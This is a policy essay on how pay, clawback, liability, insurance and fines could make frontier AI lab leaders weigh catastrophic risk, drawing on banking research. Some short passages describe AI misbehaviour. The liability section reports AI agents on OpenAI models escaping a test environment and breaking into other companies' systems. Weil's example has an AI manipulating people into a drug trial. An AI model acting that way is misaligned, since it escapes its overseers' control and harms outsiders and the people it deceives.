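Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared British banks with other British companies before and after the 2010 code. Systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one company will spread through the financial system, rose in both groups after 2010, but by less at the banks, as the regulators had hoped. Bank chief executives also became more likely than those at the other companies to leave without being forced out.

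The study is the best evidence that such rules reduce risk, but governments also tightened banks' capital requirements and supervision in those years. Those changes did not apply to ordinary companies, so they may explain part of the difference.

From 2014, the EU capped a banker's bonus at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with shareholder approval. Sakalauskaite and Harris studied pay at six large British banks between 2014 and 2019 and found that the banks mostly worked around the cap. When a banker's bonus approached 200% of fixed pay, the bank raised their fixed pay the next year by about 5% more than for similar colleagues. Total pay did not grow more slowly. Since banks can defer or claw back bonuses but not salaries, the cap reduced the share of pay that a banker could lose for a bad decision.

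Britain abolished its cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarizes a University of Houston study comparing British banks with EU banks, which kept the cap. The study found that top managers' total pay at the British banks rose by about 17% in 2024 relative to the EU banks, with almost all of the increase in variable pay. Tail risk did not rise significantly, but the British banks borrowed more and their shares moved more closely with the market.

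That result is mildly reassuring about bonuses, though a year or so is too short to observe many rare losses. The researchers suggest that strict banking regulation may have kept tail risk down. Labs have no equivalent of bank capital rules or resident inspectors, so bigger bonuses might do more damage there.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of several rules changing at once. In *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018) had people choose investments under different bonus plans. A bonus that rose with gains but ignored losses encouraged risk, while a cap or malus reduced it. But the effect weakened or disappeared when people had to hit a high target to earn a bonus, as Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019) report in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*

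A later experiment by Harris, Tanaka and Soane, with 253 participants, added competition. People took more risk when their bonus depended on beating their peers, and the cap and malus then restrained them much less. They took less risk when they could earn a bonus only if their team avoided a loss.

The stakes in these experiments were tiny compared with a founder's fortune, and the participants were not running companies. But malus worked badly under conditions that sound a lot like those at the labs, which race to release the best model and give some leaders awards with very high targets.

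### Why forced deferral can backfire

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) shows that making bankers wait longer for their pay need not make them more careful, because a bank's board can change the rest of the contract in response.

In their model, shareholders choose how careful they want a manager to be and write the cheapest contract that achieves it. They want too little care because they expect the government to bear part of the cost if the bank fails. A deferral rule doesn't change that preference, but it makes some contracts more expensive, as a tax would. It increases care only if it raises the cost of a contract that produces careless management by more than the cost of one that produces careful management.

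A modest minimum deferral period can encourage a bank to want more care from its manager, even when rivals are competing for her. Suppose she could get a package worth $20 million elsewhere, so the bank has to match that however careful it wants her to be. A board that wants her to be more careful can pay her later, when more is known about her decisions. It might pay after three years if it wants little care and after five if it wants a lot. A four-year minimum makes the three-year contract more expensive and does not affect the five-year one, which gives the board a reason to choose more care.

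A very long wait has the opposite effect. Suppose a bonus of $4 million is enough to buy moderate care and $10 million buys great care. The extra care costs shareholders $6 million and is worth $8 million to them, so they pay for it. If a rule then makes the manager wait so long that she values each promised dollar at 50 cents, the board has to double both bonuses. The extra care now costs $12 million, so shareholders no longer pay for it. This example leaves out the interest the bank earns during the wait and anything it learns about the manager, but Hoffmann and colleagues find that a long enough deferral backfires even when they include both.

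Clawback on bonuses adds little in the model, because a board that has to defer a bonus will already make it depend on the bank's survival. If rivals are competing for the manager, the board may also replace part of the bonus with salary, which she keeps whatever happens. Clawback would have to cover salaries too to recover that money.

Real banks have behaved partly as the model predicts. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that when Britain lengthened deferral for some senior staff in 2016, those staff's total pay rose by more than that of unaffected colleagues. The small share of their bonuses that banks deferred beyond the legal minimum also nearly halved. But there was no sign that banks shifted pay from bonuses to salary. Some of the affected staff may have been promoted that year, but the data did not include promotions.

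Under the model, any rule that restricts contracts should cost shareholders money, but Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?* (2016) reports that shares in the affected British institutions rose 5% in the three days around the announcement of the 2010 code. Investors may have thought that boards could not restrain pay on their own.

Modest deferral works best where employers compete fiercely for talent, as the labs do. That is encouraging for hired leaders, such as the head of a lab inside a larger company, but it is little evidence that deferral would work for founders, whose wealth comes mostly from shares they already own and not from a contract the board can rewrite. Hoffmann and colleagues also advise regulators to rely first on capital rules, which make shareholders care about the losses, and to use pay rules only as a supplement. The nearest equivalent for a lab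 would be to make the company pay for more of the harm it causes.

### Pay that loses value like a loan

Another approach is to pay executives partly in inside debt, such as an unsecured pension. *Inside Debt* (Edmans and Liu, 2011) makes the main theoretical case for it. A pension gives an executive a reason to care how much value is left in a bankruptcy, while a bonus that is forfeited in any bankruptcy does not. An executive with a $10 million pension gets $6 million if creditors recover 60 cents on the dollar, but only $1 million if they recover 10 cents. An executive who sees that the company may fail therefore still has a reason to preserve what value they can, while one with only stock may have nothing left to protect and may gamble.

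American companies first had to publish full figures for these pensions and deferred pay in early 2007. Chenyang Wei and David Yermack (2011) studied how investors reacted. Where the chief executive held a lot of inside debt, bond prices rose, share prices fell and both became less volatile. Investors evidently expected these executives to be cautious. Shareholders lost more than bondholders gained, so investors also seem to have expected some of that caution to be wasteful.

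Sjoerd van Bekkum (2016) found that American banks whose top executives held more inside debt, such as pensions, in 2006 were less risky during the financial crisis that followed, including on measures of tail risk. By contrast, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks did worse when their chief executives stood to gain or lose more from changes in the share price. The pensions may not have caused the caution, though, because cautious, old-fashioned banks may have been more likely to offer generous pensions.

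Such studies could soon become harder. In November 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed dropping the separate tables for pensions and deferred pay. Most companies would report pay for only the chief executive and the finance chief, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). Anthropic would no longer have to publish what its president, Daniela Amodei, earns. The proposal is not final, and companies would still have to disclose any important information from the old tables in some form. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) explains that most companies would first have to comply in 2029 if the SEC adopts the proposal in 2027.

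In theory, inside debt could greatly reduce the risk of disaster that the leader would accept in the early-release case. Suppose the leader swapped half of the $20 billion of stock for a $10 billion pension that would be worthless after the disaster. A successful release would add only $1 billion to the leader's wealth, while a disaster would still cost the leader $20 billion, so the break-even probability of disaster would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%. With $2.6 billion of stock and $17.4 billion of pension, it would fall to 1.3%, the same as for the company and outsiders together.

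But this would be hard for any company to arrange. If all seven Anthropic founders made the second swap, the company would owe them about $122 billion, nearly all of the $131 billion it had in hand before its listing.

Inside debt also works only if the company might fail to pay its creditors. Anthropic could pay a $50 billion court judgment, so its founders' pensions would be as safe as before, while their stock would probably lose about 5% of its value. Swapping stock for a pension therefore makes a leader care less about any harm that the company can survive.

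### Tying pay to the price of default insurance

A pension loses most of its value only once a company is in serious trouble. *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking* (Patrick Bolton, Hamid Mehran and Joel Shapiro, 2015) proposed tying pay to the price of a credit default swap, which reacts sooner. The swap works like insurance on a company's debt, paying the buyer if the company defaults, so its price rises when investors think default has become more likely. If a bank cut its chief executive's pay whenever that price rose, a dangerous strategy could cost the executive money long before the bank failed.

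Bolton and colleagues doubted that shareholders would adopt this voluntarily when they gain from the risk themselves.

The proposal suits banks because lenders provide most of their money, so an executive who considers both shareholders and lenders is considering most of the people who would lose if the bank failed. At a lab with almost no debt, shareholders already own nearly the whole company. Considering lenders as well would leave the break-even probability in the early-release case at about 9.1%, because neither group would bear the $10 trillion of harm to outsiders.

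Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power, so its suppliers have a lot to lose if it collapses. If insurance on those contracts were traded, a board could learn something about the company's finances from the price. The price would mostly depend on whether revenue was growing fast enough to pay the bills, and a lab might lower it by releasing models sooner.

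### How far clawback can lower the risk

Clawback does not depend on debt, and a lab can choose what triggers it. In the early-release case, a leader who sold half their stock for $11 billion before the harm appeared had a break-even probability of 18.2%, because a disaster would cost them only $9 billion. If the lab could recover all $11 billion, the disaster would cost them $20 billion again.

| What the lab recovers after a disaster | Leader's average loss in a disaster | Break-even probability |
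|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9 billion | 18.2% |
| Only the $1 billion that the release added to the sale price | $10 billion | 16.7% |
| The full $11 billion, but with only a 50% chance of success | $14.5 billion | 12.1% |
| The full $11 billion, with certainty | $20 billion | 9.1% |

A rule like the American one, which recovers only the excess, would barely help. Even a perfect clawback only undoes the effect of selling early and brings the leader back to 9.1%, still seven times the 1.3% that suits the company and outsiders together.

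A lab can do better by also taking money back when a leader breaks the rules, even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the early release in the example breaches the lab's published safety policy, and the leader forfeits $1.74 billion for it. The gain from a successful release shrinks from $2 billion to $0.26 billion, and the break-even probability falls to 1.3%. The penalty is less than a tenth of the leader's stake, but it works because it applies when the release succeeds, which is far more likely than the disaster that would trigger an ordinary clawback.

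The leader could try to hide the breach. If there were a 50% chance of discovery, the penalty for a hidden breach would have to be at least $3.48 billion to make hiding it as unattractive as admitting it. The penalty for concealment should therefore be more than twice the penalty for a breach that the leader reports.

None of this helps if the release follows a policy that is too weak. The leader would then be back at 9.1%, with a new reason to argue for weaker rules.

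### Terms for a lab's clawback policy

A workable policy would name the harm that triggers it, such as a certain number of deaths or amount of damage that an independent investigation attributes mainly to the lab's model. The trigger should not depend on fault, as in the American accounting rule, because a lab's leaders could argue for years about whether anyone was careless. A no-fault trigger would sometimes punish a careful but unlucky leader, and people would want higher pay to accept that risk.

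Breaches of the safety policy need equally specific terms, such as "releasing a model before completing the tests listed in the policy". A term like "failing to take safety seriously" would be impossible to enforce. Changes to the safety policy should apply only to models that the lab has not yet started training, so that a leader can't remove a test that a model is about to fail. Concealment should cover hiding or altering test results that the board, a regulator or an outside evaluator was entitled to see. The clawback policy should also state that warning the public about a danger never triggers it, since OpenAI's exit agreements used the threat of lost equity to discourage criticism.

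The people who decide whether a breach occurred should not lose money by finding one. Most directors and executives own stock that could fall on the news. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could appoint a panel to decide, since its trustees have no financial interest in the company. OpenAI's Foundation is less suitable because its charitable budget depends on the share price. A majority owner such as Musk could replace any panel he disliked, so at SpaceX an outside body would have to make the decision under a contract that he could not cancel alone. Once the panel finds that a trigger has occurred, recovery should be automatic. While it investigates, the lab should freeze the leader's stock, as British banks are expected to freeze bonuses.

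The clawback period should start at each model's release, not at the pay award. If a leader received stock in 2027 and approved a dangerous release in 2030, a four-year period starting with the award would end only a year after the decision. The period should also continue after the leader leaves, so that leaders can't escape clawback by resigning.

The more slowly disasters emerge, the longer the period should be. Under the same assumptions as the earlier table on stock sales, if half of disasters strike within five years, a four-year period would cover about 43% of them and a ten-year period 75%. Ten years is also the longest clawback period Britain has used for bankers.

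Getting money back after ten years is hard, because people spend it, give it away or move it abroad. To make recovery easier, a lab could let leaders sell their shares but keep most of the proceeds in an escrow account, invested in a broad mix of other assets, until the period ends. Leaders would no longer be exposed to ordinary falls in the lab's share price, which should make a long wait more acceptable, but they would still forfeit the account if a trigger occurred. Charities that receive donated shares would have to accept similar terms, or a gift would put the money out of reach.

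The policy also has to stop leaders from passing the risk to someone else. Leaders can pass it on with a "collar", a pair of option contracts that limits both the loss and the gain on a block of shares. Suppose the leader in the early-release case holds all $20 billion of stock but has a collar that limits losses and gains to 10%. A disaster would then cost the leader $2 billion, the same as the gain from success, and the break-even probability would rise from 9.1% to 50%.

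Borrowing can have a similar effect. If the leader borrowed $5 billion against the shares, and the lender could seize only the shares if the loan went unpaid, the leader would still have the $5 billion after a disaster. The break-even probability would be 11.8%. A ban should cover hedging, pledging shares as security, and bets against the lab through relatives or trusts. An independent custodian could hold the shares to enforce the ban. The lab should not buy its leaders insurance against clawback or reimburse them for what they lose. American rules already forbid both for pay recovered after an accounting correction.

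A board can write these terms into new awards, but it can't apply them to shares a founder already owns without the founder's consent. A policy covering only new awards would hardly affect Anthropic's founders, whose existing shares are worth far more. Investors have the most power to ask for such consent before they invest, but Anthropic has already sold its shares to the public. Its founders could still agree voluntarily before mid-May 2027, when they can start selling again.

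## Personal liability, company liability and insurance

A law can put a founder's existing shares at risk without the consent that a clawback policy would need, because courts can make people pay for harm out of almost anything they own. American law once imposed a similar liability on bankers and bank shareholders, who could lose more than they had invested if their bank failed.

### Bankers whose wedding date set their liability

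In early nineteenth-century America, a husband gained control of most of the property his wife brought to the marriage, so his creditors could seize it. Later laws protected the wife's property from them, but in New England a banker benefited only if he married after his state's law changed. Two bankers with the same job and household wealth could therefore have very different amounts at risk.

Suppose a banker and his wife have $50,000 each. A risky set of loans would either earn the household $5,000 or ruin the bank and leave him with debts he can't cover. The household would break even on average at a 4.8% chance of ruin if creditors can take both spouses' money, and at a 9.1% chance if they can take only his.

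Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used these laws to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers married after a change in the law borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for bankers whose liability fell most. The study found no evidence that limiting liability increased local investment, so the extra risk doesn't seem to have helped the local economy.

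This is the strongest historical evidence that personal liability makes leaders more careful, because the difference in liability came from family law rather than from a contract the bank designed. Bankers who married later were probably younger and perhaps bolder, but youth alone would not explain why the effect grew with the amount of protection.

The threat worked because these bankers had property outside the bank. The leader in the early-release case has only $1 billion outside the company, so unlimited personal liability would raise the loss in a disaster from $20 billion to $21 billion and lower the break-even probability from 9.1% to 8.7%. It would have a much larger effect on a leader who had already sold half the stock, lowering the break-even probability from 18.2% to 8.7%, because creditors could take the proceeds of the sale, much as with a clawback that never expires.

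### Double liability for bank shareholders

From 1817 until the 1930s, most American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 lost the share and could owe up to another $100 to the bank's creditors. Some states gave their banks ordinary limited liability instead, which lets researchers compare the two.

Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not keep banks stable when distress was widespread. In his data for 1892 to 1930, banks in limited-liability states failed more often than banks in double-liability states in normal times, but less often in crises.

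Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, found a clearer result for the Great Depression. They compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighboring states within the same Federal Reserve district. Banks with limited liability were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble, 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over by another bank, a common fate for failing banks at the time. The conclusion held when they used nationally regulated banks, which had double liability everywhere, to adjust for local conditions.

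Because shareholders paid only after a bank failed, their payments could not have prevented the failure. The difference must have come from how bankers or depositors behaved. Many managers and directors owned large stakes, so they had a reason to be careful. But depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw their money from banks whose owners had promised to pay less.

Researchers disagree about how double liability affected lending. Mitchener and Richardson, in *Long-run Consequences of the New Deal Financial Legislation*, find that banks whose owners faced extra liability made fewer loans for each dollar of capital, and so could survive larger losses. Bodenhorn (2015), in *Double Liability at Early American Banks*, finds that switching to double liability led banks to borrow more relative to their capital. Depositors may have been more willing to lend to a bank whose owners faced extra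 liability. In Aldunate and colleagues' sample, banks with and without double liability had similar levels of borrowing and cash in 1928.

During the Depression, double liability meant bills for thousands of shareholders who had no part in running the failed banks and were already short of money. This caused resentment, and with deposit insurance available, states soon repealed the rule.

A modern version of double liability would have to use the market price of a share, because the face value is now often a fraction of a cent. If every shareholder in the early-release case owed the value of their shares a second time, and could pay, the shareholders' break-even probability would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%. The leader's would fall only to 8.7%, because the leader has little other wealth. Double liability would put most of the pressure on diversified investors, who cannot outvote the founders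 at Anthropic, SpaceX or Meta.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain introduced a different kind of personal accountability for bankers in 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each top manager has a written statement of the parts of the business they answer for. If the firm breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The most serious cases can lead to prison. Copying the system for AI would mean naming the executives who answer for safety tests, security and the decision to release a model, so that nobody could later claim that a committee made the decision.

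Regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reports that it led to 34 investigations by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and one successful enforcement action over that period. The pace has picked up a little. Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* reports that the FCA opened cases against seven senior managers, three of them chief executives, between November 2024 and July 2025. The law firm suspects they work at smaller companies. The 101 investigations of all kinds that the FCA closed in those months had lasted 62 months on average. A lab leader who sold their stock evenly over four years would have none left by the end of a case of that length.

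Personal fines can also be small. In April 2026 the FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of BancTrust Investment Bank, £99,600 for breaking its conduct rules (Stephenson Harwood, *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*). He has challenged the decision before a tribunal. The FCA's fines totalled more than £129 million in 2025/26.

Managers may take more care because they know who would get the blame, so a short list of punishments does not prove that the regime fails. But the government is now loosening it. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a bill introduced in May 2026 would let firms notify the FCA of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval first. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee has asked the FCA to tell financial firms by the end of 2026 what it expects of senior managers when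 AI harms customers. That guidance would cover a bank that uses a model but not the lab that built it.

For very rich leaders, bans and prison are more promising than fines because no one else can serve the penalty. Suppose the leader in the early-release case would give up $5 billion to stay out of prison. If prison followed only a disaster, the break-even probability would fall from 9.1% to 7.4%. If skipping a required safety test also carried a 30% chance of prison even without a disaster, the break-even probability would fall to 2%.

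*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites two US Supreme Court cases, from 1943 and 1975, that upheld convictions of executives who had not committed the offense themselves. Executives could be convicted even if they didn't know about the offense, but not if they showed that they had been powerless to prevent it. Slabe's own proposal targets the company, which would be guilty if its AI system caused serious harm, unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. A court could order a convicted company to withdraw the model, which would take away the leader's gain as well as the company's.

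### Who pays when a court fines a leader

Companies usually protect their executives from personal liability. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and many other large companies, lets a company reimburse executives for damages, settlements and fines in most lawsuits brought by outsiders, if the executives acted in good faith. Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which can pay when the company is not allowed to or has gone bankrupt. These policies normally exclude deliberate fraud, but an honest but reckless misjudgment about a model's safety would not usually count as fraud.

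If a court ordered the leader in the early-release case to pay $500 million and the company reimbursed it, the leader would bear the cost only as a shareholder. The leader owns one seventy-fifth of the shares, so that share of the cost would be about $6.7 million. If an insurer paid instead, the leader would lose almost nothing.

Without this protection, cautious people might refuse to serve as directors, leaving the job to those who worry less about being sued. A narrower rule could let companies pay legal costs but not penalties. The FCA already forbids firms from paying fines it imposes on their staff, and a law on AI labs could likewise forbid them from paying the fines of executives who break safety rules.

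### What companies already owe

American courts can already make a lab pay if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers injury or property damage as a result. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a lab that asks its model to write a computer worm as a test and lets the worm escape. Courts would compare the lab's precautions with those of its rivals. But victims may never learn that AI was involved, or may struggle to prove which model it was, and lawsuits can take years or decades.

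Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that this standard, called negligence, requires too little. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. A court would similarly ask whether a lab had run the usual tests, and probably not whether it should have released such a powerful model at all. Weil favors strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. The law already applies strict liability to people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

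The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a 2026 model bill for American states, would apply strict liability to frontier labs. It covers disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Victims could seek the full amount from any lab that helped develop the AI model, and that lab could then seek contributions from the others. A lab that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would be liable for foreseeable disasters in the five years after publication.

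The bill might also make some leaders personally liable. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls a lab through day-to-day authority over building or releasing models. That could include a chief executive, but the definition excludes passive investors and ordinary board members. The bill voids contracts that make anyone other than a frontier developer cover a developer's liability. Since the lab is a frontier developer, it could apparently still reimburse its chief executive. Read literally, the same clause might void the lab's liability insurance, which would leave less money for victims.

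### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

When a company pays damages, its leader loses money mainly through the fall in the share price. In the early-release case, each $75 billion of damages costs the leader $1 billion, until the company has nothing left.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that strict liability handles this judgment-proof problem worse than negligence does. He imagines a company worth $5 billion whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three levels of safety:

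| Safety level | Cost | Chance of disaster | Average harm | Average loss to the company if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive level is by far the best for society. But under strict liability, the basic level costs the company least. Including the company's average loss, the total is $60 million for the basic level, $75 million for the advanced level and $205 million for the comprehensive level.

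Negligence gives the company another reason to spend more, since enough care could free it from liability altogether. If a court would accept the advanced level as reasonable care, the company would pay $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million. Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives the company an incentive to adopt the comprehensive level, but on these numbers that incentive is too weak. If courts demanded that level, complying would cost $200 million, and a risk-neutral company would choose the basic level and risk being held liable.

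Ramakrishnan also points out that a negligence standard gives a lab's lawyers a better argument inside the company, because they can tell its leaders that more testing might save the lab from bankruptcy. This argument matters most to leaders who hold a lot of stock.

### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages to get around the limit on what a company can pay. When an AI system does modest harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company may be able to afford compensation for those injuries, but a system that deceives people could have done far worse elsewhere.

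Suppose the early release carries a 2% chance of disaster and near misses are 20 times as common. A disaster would do $10 trillion of harm to outsiders, so the company would have to pay $500 billion in damages for each near miss for its average payment to match the average harm. The leader's share of each payment would be about $6.7 billion. These damages would turn the leader's average gain of $1.56 billion from releasing early into an average loss of $1.1 billion, so the leader would wait. If courts always set the damages correctly, the leader's break-even probability of disaster would fall to 1.3%, the same as for the company and outsiders combined, without any change to the leader's pay.

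How well punitive damages can deter catastrophic risks depends on how common near misses are. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms 1,000 times as large as a company or its insurers could pay for. With only ten, punitive damages probably could not deter the worst risks. If near misses were five times as common as disasters in the early-release case, the damages for each near miss would have to be $2 trillion, more than the company is worth.

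Courts would also have to put a dollar value on harm that didn't happen. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages much above nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, although it has sometimes considered the harm that could have followed. If punitive damages were nine times the compensation, a near miss that did $10 million of damage would cost the company $100 million in total and the leader about $1.3 million.

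Liability also depends on someone suing. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of at least two companies, one of them Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to the investigation that Slabe cites. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Hugging Face did not sue and instead worked with OpenAI to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Even huge damages would have cost Altman little directly, since he owns no OpenAI stock.

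### The danger of not looking

Liability can also discourage labs from finding out how dangerous their models are. If a lab tests for a dangerous ability and finds it, the result is evidence that the lab knew of the danger. Without the test, the lab could say it didn't know. Ramakrishnan argues that any rule that makes companies pay for harm has this effect to some degree, but he considers it especially worrying in AI because the labs employ most of the people who could discover the risks, and some of the worst risks are still poorly understood.

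A lab that has already caused a disaster may become more reckless while it waits for the verdict. If the damages will probably bankrupt it, its shareholders would lose little more from a second disaster, while a new product might earn enough to save their investment. Similarly, in Carpenter's model, a manager whose options are nearly worthless takes more risk.

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that could help. One would impose extra damages when a lab had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm it caused. Another would make officers and directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the lab had not hired competent, independent experts to look for that kind of risk. Leaders could easily avoid that liability by hiring the experts, so it is better targeted than liability for every disaster. But it would still take effect only after a catastrophe, when a founder would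 already have lost most of their wealth. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, and wants the law to require labs to investigate risks in advance and have independent parties check the work.

Lawsuits also bring some information to light. Families suing OpenAI over suicides allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to beat Google by a day, and overruled staff who wanted more time for safety tests. These allegations are unproven, but a trial that examined them could damage Altman's reputation, even though he has no stock to lose.

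*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting labs from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models if the labs choose to meet the standards of a government-approved private certifier. This should make labs less afraid of what their own tests might show. It would only slightly weaken deterrence against disasters too large for a lab to pay for, but would weaken it more against moderate ones. The results would depend heavily on how strict the certifiers were.

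### Making labs pay for one another's disasters

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier lab could not pay all the damages it owed, the other frontier labs would have to cover the rest. Each would contribute according to how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. American insurers already support the customers of failed insurers in a similar way.

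This would not change the leader's break-even probability in the early-release case, so any improvement has to come from pressure by rivals. Suppose three rival labs are worth $2 trillion each and the early release has a 5% chance of disaster. The rivals' shareholders would lose everything in a disaster, an expected loss of $300 billion, while the releasing lab's shareholders would have an expected gain of $67.5 billion. The rivals would be better off paying the lab $100 billion to finish its tests.

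Such a large payment might tempt labs to threaten dangerous releases to collect it. Friedman expects cooperation to take more ordinary forms, such as shared safety tools, outside audits and a common insurance fund that charges careless labs more. He would exempt these agreements from antitrust law if necessary. The agreements could work for labs that let others inspect them, but rivals have no obvious way to force a founder with majority control to slow down.

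Friedman would normally make a lab spend everything it has before the other labs contribute, so that it can't rely on them to save it. He allows exceptions, such as for a lab close to an important safety breakthrough. An exception would also preserve the value of the lab leader's stock, so the leader should forfeit those shares if one is granted.

### Compulsory insurance

The advantage of insurance over a lawsuit is that the company pays before anything goes wrong. If an insurer could judge the danger of each release and charge accordingly, a risky release would cost the lab more as soon as its leader approved it. That cost would lower the share price, and with it the value of the leader's own shares.

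The table shows the leader's break-even probability in the early-release case if the lab had to insure against harm to outsiders, at a premium equal to the average payout:

| Harm the policy covers | Leader's break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| $500 billion | 7.1% |
| $2 trillion | 4.2% |
| $10 trillion | 1.3% |

Full insurance would solve the problem, but nobody sells it, and Anthropic has warned that insurers may lack the capacity to provide it. Weil adds that regulators would first need to estimate the most harm each system could do, which would require better methods for testing models.

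Insurance that charges careful and careless labs the same premium could be worse than none, because the insurer would bear a $50 billion judgment that would otherwise have cost the leader $667 million.

The American nuclear industry combines insurance with shared liability. Operators must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site, and after a larger accident the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits their liability beyond that. Weil objects to copying the limit for AI because it was meant to guarantee victims some compensation rather than to prevent the worst accidents.

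### Fines compared with founders' stakes

Fines avoid the need for a victim who can sue, and regulators can impose them before anyone gets hurt. But the largest fines in the main American laws on frontier AI are tiny next to what the labs' founders own. Here is what they would cost someone with 1.4% of a company, about the stake of each Anthropic founder:

| Law or proposal | Largest fine on the company | Founder's share |
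|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $14,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $14,000 to $42,000 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | $5 million per violation, with no limit for harm to critical infrastructure | $70,000 |
| EU AI Act, for a company with $100 billion of yearly sales | 3% of worldwide sales, or $3 billion | $42 million |

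Even the European fine would reduce a $20 billion stake by only about 0.2%, or $40 million. In the early-release case, subtracting that from the leader's $2 billion gain would leave the break-even probability at 8.9%. A fine for releasing early would have to be about $130 billion to lower that probability to 1.3%.

The publicity from a violation could matter more than the fine. If the news lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%, each founder would lose about $200 million, more than 14,000 times their share of a $1 million fine. Investors would react that strongly only if they thought the violation threatened future profits. If they learned that the lab had saved three months by skipping a test and paid only a $1 million fine, the share price might rise.

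## Boards, safety bonuses and the pay of those who judge risk

Few penalties are large enough to worry someone with $20 billion of stock. A lab could instead give the final say on risky releases to people who own no stock. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given such people power over their boards. Legal scholars disagree about whether these overseers will do too little or too much.

### Why overseers might give way

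*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, predicts that they will do too little. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers a high price for a "clean" company, planning to run it in a "dirty" but more profitable way. Each shareholder knows that a few votes won't decide the outcome, so even those who would like the company to stay clean sell their shares. Boards that fear such a bid adopt the dirty approach themselves before one is made.

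Founders usually respond by taking power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The chapter argues that they should guard instead against the employees and suppliers it calls "superstakeholders", who want profit as much as any shareholder and can also cripple the company by leaving. Labs need scarce researchers and huge amounts of computing power, and they have paid for both partly in equity. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

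Staff paid only a salary might push for caution, since a failed company can't pay wages. Equity changes this because staff who hold it gain a lot if a risky strategy works.

### Why overseers might do harm

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) accept that overseers may give way but worry more that they won't. Nobody can replace directors who choose their own successors, and no bonus can reward them for "benefiting humanity" because the goal is too vague to measure. Such directors might hurt both investors and their own cause.

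The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about 20 years. Then in July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever permanently allowed the Israeli company to make the sales that the directors had tried to end.

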